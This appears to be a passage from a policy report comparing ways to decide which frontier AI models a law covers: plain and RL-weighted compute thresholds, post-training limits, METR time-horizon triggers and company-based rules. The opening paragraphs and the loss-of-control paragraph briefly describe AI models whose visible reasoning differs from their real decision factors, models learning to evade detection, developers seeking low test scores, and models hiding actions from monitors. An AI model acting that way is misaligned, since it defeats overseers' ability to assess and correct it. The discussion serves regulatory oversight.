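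These checks depend on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing, but Caparelli Piochi notes that visible reasoning can differ from the factors that determine a model's answer. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because the same methods would probably have caught something more serious. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

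Regulators could also check a model's official test score against the developer's own use of the model. A company that wants a low score still wants its model to do useful research, so records of internal work should show what the model can do at its best. OpenAI already publishes such figures and has called for a law requiring AI companies to track and report indicators of AI speeding up its own development. A rule could require developers to disclose the longest tasks their models complete in practice and their best internal test results. If these showed much greater ability than the official score, the regulator could order a new test.

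### Software tasks and other risks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while ordinary work often depends on other people, knowledge of earlier decisions and goals that change. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers overall quality and not only what a program can check. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

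OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, shows how much measured autonomy can vary within one company. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

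Applying METR's formula to the October figures, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The calculation here makes no such adjustment, so the match is partly luck. Naam estimates Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes.

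METR's chart, by contrast, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the actual figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project. A specialist who knows the project can work up to about ten times as fast, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. The rest is probably because messy work is harder for the models.

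This matters a lot for a law that claims to identify models able to do a day's work unaided, but less for one that uses the horizon only to rank models and select a few for closer examination. The second use assumes that the models with the longest horizons on METR's tasks also tend to be the most capable elsewhere. METR found similar growth in other fields, though at different absolute levels, which gives this assumption some support. RL could make the assumption less reliable, because developers get the largest gains on tasks where a program can check the answer, and those tasks are also the easiest to include in a test suite.

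Measured autonomy also predicts some dangers better than others. METR's tasks are fairly relevant to cyberattacks, because attacking a large network is a long software project and some of the tasks involve cybersecurity. But a person making a biological weapon would do the laboratory work themselves and might only need a model to give good answers to a series of short questions. A model with a time horizon of a few minutes could be dangerous in this way, and an autonomy trigger would miss it however accurate the measurement was.

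Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. A long horizon suggests that a model could carry out an extended plan against its developer's wishes, but doesn't show whether it would. METR separated these questions in its work on Opus 5.5, assessing the effect on AI research without trying to judge the model's alignment. To carry out such a plan, a model would also need abilities that a coding suite barely tests, such as hiding its actions from the people monitoring it. Regulators could test for these separately when a model has a long horizon.

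## Predictability, and the four rules applied to the same models

Developers reserve chips and plan releases months ahead, so a rule is easier to follow if they can tell early whether it will apply to them. They can tell earliest with a plain compute total and latest with a measured time horizon. An RL weight and a post-training threshold fall in between, because developers often decide how much RL to do during the run.

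### When a developer would know

Pinsent Masons explains that under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. To work out when a developer would learn this, the JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* divides planning and training into six stages.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
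|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size, most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Compute estimate based on small trial runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
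| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual chip use |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute |

Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits its resources, because by then its estimate is reliable but it hasn't yet used most of the compute. They aren't consistent about when this happens. They say developers would know one to three weeks before training, but they also recommend a first notice three to four weeks before, when a developer might still be running its scaling experiments. The legal deadline is looser than any of these dates. A developer that became certain five days before training could wait until the ninth day of the run to notify the Commission.

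A developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk has to make the case itself. According to Orrick, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, so the developer can't safely postpone its duties while it waits for an answer. Before training, the developer has no model to test, so it can do little more than point to similar models.

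When a rule gives RL compute extra weight, a late decision to extend RL can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer plans 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 of RL. With w = 5, the weighted total is 8.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The model is still improving near the end of the RL run, so the developer extends RL to 9 × 10^23. The plain total rises only from 6.5 × 10^24 to 6.9 × 10^24, but the weighted total reaches 1.05 × 10^25. If 10,000 chips each sustain 1.5 × 10^14 operations a second during RL, the model crosses the threshold after a little over two days of extra training. The whole extension takes about three days, so it could end well before a notice is due.

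A rule could avoid this by having developers declare the most RL compute they might use. Erben and colleagues already suggest that developers report the minimum and maximum planned length of training. A developer that declared a maximum of 9 × 10^23 would know before pre-training that the law might cover its model, and it would have to notify the regulator again before exceeding that figure. Some developers would give notice for models that never cross the threshold, but an unnecessary notice is a small burden.

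A post-training threshold is more predictable than a weight because each extra operation counts only once. But the planning period is shorter than for pre-training because the developer already has an architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. Only a short time might pass between deciding on a large RL run and finishing it. If the developer trains a model continuously, there may be no separate run to report. Erben and colleagues suggest notification then when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

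A developer can be certain whether a model meets an autonomy trigger only after training it and then testing it for at least a week or two, though a leading developer could often guess the result earlier. If its last model had a horizon of five hours and horizons keep doubling every 131 days, a successor six months later would have a horizon of about 13 hours. The developer of an unusual model, such as a small one distilled from a much stronger teacher, has no such trend to use. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to have developers predict their models' test results before full training. This would show regulators how well a developer understands its own model, but a prediction is too uncertain to decide whether the law applies.

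### Revising the rules

How a threshold should change depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to keep covering the leading models has to rise with the size of training runs, which grows four- to fivefold a year on the JRC study's figures. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, it would reach about 4.5 × 10^25 after one year. If the threshold is meant to keep covering models of a fixed ability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. On the estimate that MIRI's team used, it would fall to about a third of its level each year, or from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the first year.

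An autonomy limit doesn't have to fall when training becomes more efficient, because it is based directly on measured ability. But if it is meant to select the leading models, it has to rise even faster than a compute threshold. With horizons doubling every 131 days, an eight-hour limit would have to rise to about 55 hours in a year, well beyond what METR's January suite can measure reliably.

An RL weight gives the regulator a second number to revise, in addition to the threshold, and changes to the two can have the same effect. For a model with equal amounts of pre-training and RL compute, raising the weight w from 3 to 5 is equivalent to lowering the threshold by a third. A regulator that changed both at once would have to explain the combined effect, or developers couldn't tell whether the rule had become stricter.

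The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but developers can't tell when it will. Article 51(3), as published by the Commission, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change but sets no timetable. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross the existing threshold within months.

Erben and colleagues describe three ways to make such revisions. The Commission could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, review it at fixed intervals, or have an expert body assess it continuously. They lean towards continuous assessment because a permanent body would build expertise and could react to sudden advances. To make it less disruptive, they would have the regulator publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. Applying a new threshold only to training runs that start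 after it takes effect would also help.

The American states have written 10^26 into their statutes. California's Department of Technology can recommend a different definition, but the legislature has to adopt it. This makes the figure predictable in the short term, although developers can't know what a later legislature will do, and the law may become outdated before it is changed.

A federal law could let an agency update the definition, but the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describes several obstacles in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. The final rule usually takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several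 months. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting chip sales to China.

Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, but a court deferred to the department because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024. A court would now decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had given the department authority to define the term.

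This matters more for an RL weight than for a higher or lower threshold. If Congress let an agency update "the quantity of training compute" and the agency announced that each RL operation would count five times, developers could argue that the agency had changed what the law measures. Replacing compute with a time horizon would be even riskier. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of AI. A court might strike down the change even if Congress had given the agency broad power to update the definition.

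Congress could reduce these problems by naming the permitted changes in the statute. For example, it could let the agency set w anywhere from 1 to 5, once a year, for training runs that haven't begun. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend limits of this kind, with regular reviews and a clause stating which models the law is meant to cover. Such a clause could prevent an agency from extending a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

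### How many models a threshold would cover

The number of covered models affects how many developers have duties and how many assessments a regulator must carry out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number by projecting the world's supply of AI compute and estimating how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

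| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, all models so far | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP, all models so far | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP, all models so far | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, while a relative threshold, tied to the largest training run, covers about 15 new models a year, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think regulators should concentrate on. But a relative threshold is harder to plan for, because a developer may not know how much compute its competitors are using. Kumar and Manning give the example of setting the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Since training can take up to six months, the law would also have to apply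 the threshold in force when a run starts to the whole run.

The forecast for 10^26 may be too high, at least in the short term. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceeded that figure after Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 models by 2027, which is also below Kumar and Manning's median of 47 for the end of that year. Limited disclosure by developers could also explain the difference. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on trends from 2017 to 2023, before reasoning models, and used a database that leaves out less notable models.

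An RL weight would increase the number of models covered by a fixed threshold. In the earlier case where every model uses equal amounts of pre-training and RL compute, w = 5 would triple each model's total, which would in effect lower the American threshold to 3.3 × 10^25. Interpolating between Kumar and Manning's medians gives about 120 covered models by the end of 2028 instead of 81. A threshold tied to the largest training run would still cover the same models, because the largest model's total would triple too.

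### Four models under four rules

The table applies four rules to four invented models. Model A is a general model with pre-training compute just below the EU's threshold, B is a large chat model with little RL, C is the small, RL-heavy model from earlier sections, and D is a small model distilled from a stronger one. All the horizons are assumptions, chosen to show how the rules can give different results.

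| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other training (FLOP) | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| RL (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Assumed 50% horizon | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| Plain total above 10^25 | Yes (1.02 × 10^25) | Yes (3.03 × 10^25) | No (4.8 × 10^24) | No (10^24) |
| Weighted total above 10^25, w = 5 | Yes (1.5 × 10^25) | Yes (3.15 × 10^25) | Yes (1.68 × 10^25) | No (10^24) |
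| Post-training above 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Horizon above 8 hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The table counts all non-RL training for A, B and C as pre-training. D stays within the post-training limit even if all of its training counts as post-training, because its total is exactly 10^24 and the limit applies only above that amount.

The plain total covers A and B, while the eight-hour limit covers C and D. If a legislature cares only about autonomy, the plain total misclassifies all four models. It wouldn't necessarily be wrong about most models, since those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The example shows only that heavy RL and distillation can each produce a model that a plain total misses. The RL weight corrects the result for C but not for D, which has no RL compute to multiply.

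The post-training limit treats A and C alike, although A is larger and less autonomous. It does not cover B, and that might suit a legislature worried about models working unsupervised for long periods. But B could still help someone make a biological weapon, and a large model with broad knowledge may be more useful for that than a small one trained mainly on programming.

Some of these results depend on how the regulator counts compute. A has the same compute as the model in the earlier counting example, so if only updates count, its RL compute falls to 9 × 10^23 FLOP and neither the plain threshold nor the post-training limit covers it. With w = 5, the weighted rule still covers both A, at 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and C, at about 1.3 × 10^25. A weight can make the exact count matter more for a model near the threshold, but here it moves both models far enough above the threshold that the choice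 of formula doesn't change the result.

The autonomy results are less certain. If the horizon estimates had intervals proportionally as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, D's would run from about 5 to 20 hours and A's from about 3 to 14. A law would cover none of the four models if it required the lower bound to exceed eight hours, but it would cover A, C and D if it used the upper bound.

None of these models would reach the American threshold of 10^26 under either the plain total or the weighted total. The highest figure is B's weighted total of 3.15 × 10^25.

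### Combining the rules

Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the first filter and pairing it with capability tests, which correspond more closely to risk. They reject the objection that longer thinking has made training compute irrelevant, because a model with more training compute still tends to do better at any fixed amount of inference compute.

The next table applies several combinations to the four models. In the first three, a model has to pass a compute filter before anyone tests it, and the duties apply only if its horizon exceeds eight hours.

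| Combination | Models tested | Models with duties |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total above 10^25, then the horizon test | A, B | None |
| Weighted total above 10^25, then the horizon test | A, B, C | C |
| Post-training above 10^24, then the horizon test | A, C | C |
| Plain total or horizon, either one sufficient | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Plain total, with RL compute reported separately | None | A, B |

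A filter followed by a test saves regulators a lot of work, but the test can't catch models the filter misses. None of the three filters selects D, so nobody measures its nine-hour horizon. If the filter is a plain total, the regulator tests the two less autonomous models and misses the two more autonomous ones.

Lowering the filter below 10^24 FLOP would bring in D, but it would also bring in the 50 to 100 models that MIRI's team counted above that level by mid-2025, and all those released since. At one to two weeks per test, one team would need two to four years to test 100 models one after another. A simpler test could shorten this, though it would probably miss some capable models.

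A better way to include D would be to test any model distilled from one that the law already covers, however much compute the student used. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that rules aimed at specific risks may have to extend to distilled models, and that regulators could combine duplicate paperwork for similar models. The testing rule works if the same company trains both models or if the teacher's owner agrees to the distillation. If a company distils a competitor's model without permission, the regulator has to find out in some other way.

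If either a high compute total or a long horizon is sufficient, the rule covers all four models in principle. But someone still has to test C and D, and a developer below the compute threshold would have a reason not to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for and reporting those capabilities. A duty to test would reduce this problem, but the law would have to base that duty on something other than the test's result.

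The combinations are more useful when the duties come in tiers. Crossing a compute threshold could require a developer to notify the regulator, secure the model and have it tested. Heavier duties, such as an outside review before release, would apply only to models with a long horizon. The developers of A and B would then have light duties instead of none. The EU's process already has a weaker version of the second step, since the developer of B could cite the model's short horizon to argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission wouldn't have to accept that argument, because autonomy is only one of its concerns.

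The mildest option is to keep the plain total and require developers to report their RL compute separately, without attaching further duties to that figure. Developers would have less reason to relabel RL as other training, because relabeling wouldn't change their obligations. Regulators would also get data for estimating w or choosing a post-training limit. But only developers already above the threshold would have to report, so regulators would learn about A and B but not C, the model for which RL makes the largest difference.

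### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by regulating large developers as organisations. Under their proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law might cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a law could instead count only spending on compute. Nobody would have to separate RL from pre-training, decide how to treat failed runs or work out whether an updated model is a new one.

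A company also knows its budget before it knows a model's final compute or test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than their training methods, so legislators would need to revise the rule less often. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. By contrast, American law regulates drugs product by product because a medicine already on the market doesn't usually become more dangerous when its manufacturer's internal processes change.

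Regulating the company also covers risks that don't belong to any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A weaker model might supply dangerous biological knowledge to a stronger one that lacks it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models, with extra reports before major decisions. From the start, these reports would include models used only inside the company.

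A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this because banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and few companies are large enough to be worth watching. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines an affiliate as a person that directly or indirectly controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another. The law combines affiliates' revenue to determine which developers are large.

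Illinois, however, applies its $500 million revenue test only to developers that already have a model above 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins. The revenue test narrows that group but doesn't replace the compute test, so the state still has to count RL compute to decide who is covered. None of the four models discussed above would bring a company under the law, however large the company was.

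The revenue test makes some duties easier to anticipate, since a company knows its revenue for the previous year. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. But revenue is a poor measure of AI development. A well-funded laboratory with no products could spend billions on training and stay below $500 million in revenue, while a large retailer would exceed that figure without training any models. Spending on AI research is a closer measure, although companies could dispute which costs count.

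The main weakness of company-based rules is that capable models can be cheap to build. At MIRI's rough estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the final training runs for all four models would cost about $46 million in total, and D's would cost about $1 million. Research, failed runs and salaries would add to this, but a company could plausibly build C or D on far less than $1 billion a year. If a company above the limit built all four models, the rule would cover them without any of them having to be measured.

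Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's warning about models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many such models, and say they have no very good answer for regulating the models it would leave out. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first. Arnold and Bernardo prefer to combine compute with other measures for now, arguing that the particular problems of advanced models come from the models, not their creators, who vary considerably.

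The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a single model above 10^26 FLOP could bring the whole company under the law, with duties that apply to everything it does. If the developer of such a model also built C and D, it would have to include them in its risk assessments, and no one would need to weight their RL compute or measure their horizons. A separate company that built only C and D would still have no duties.
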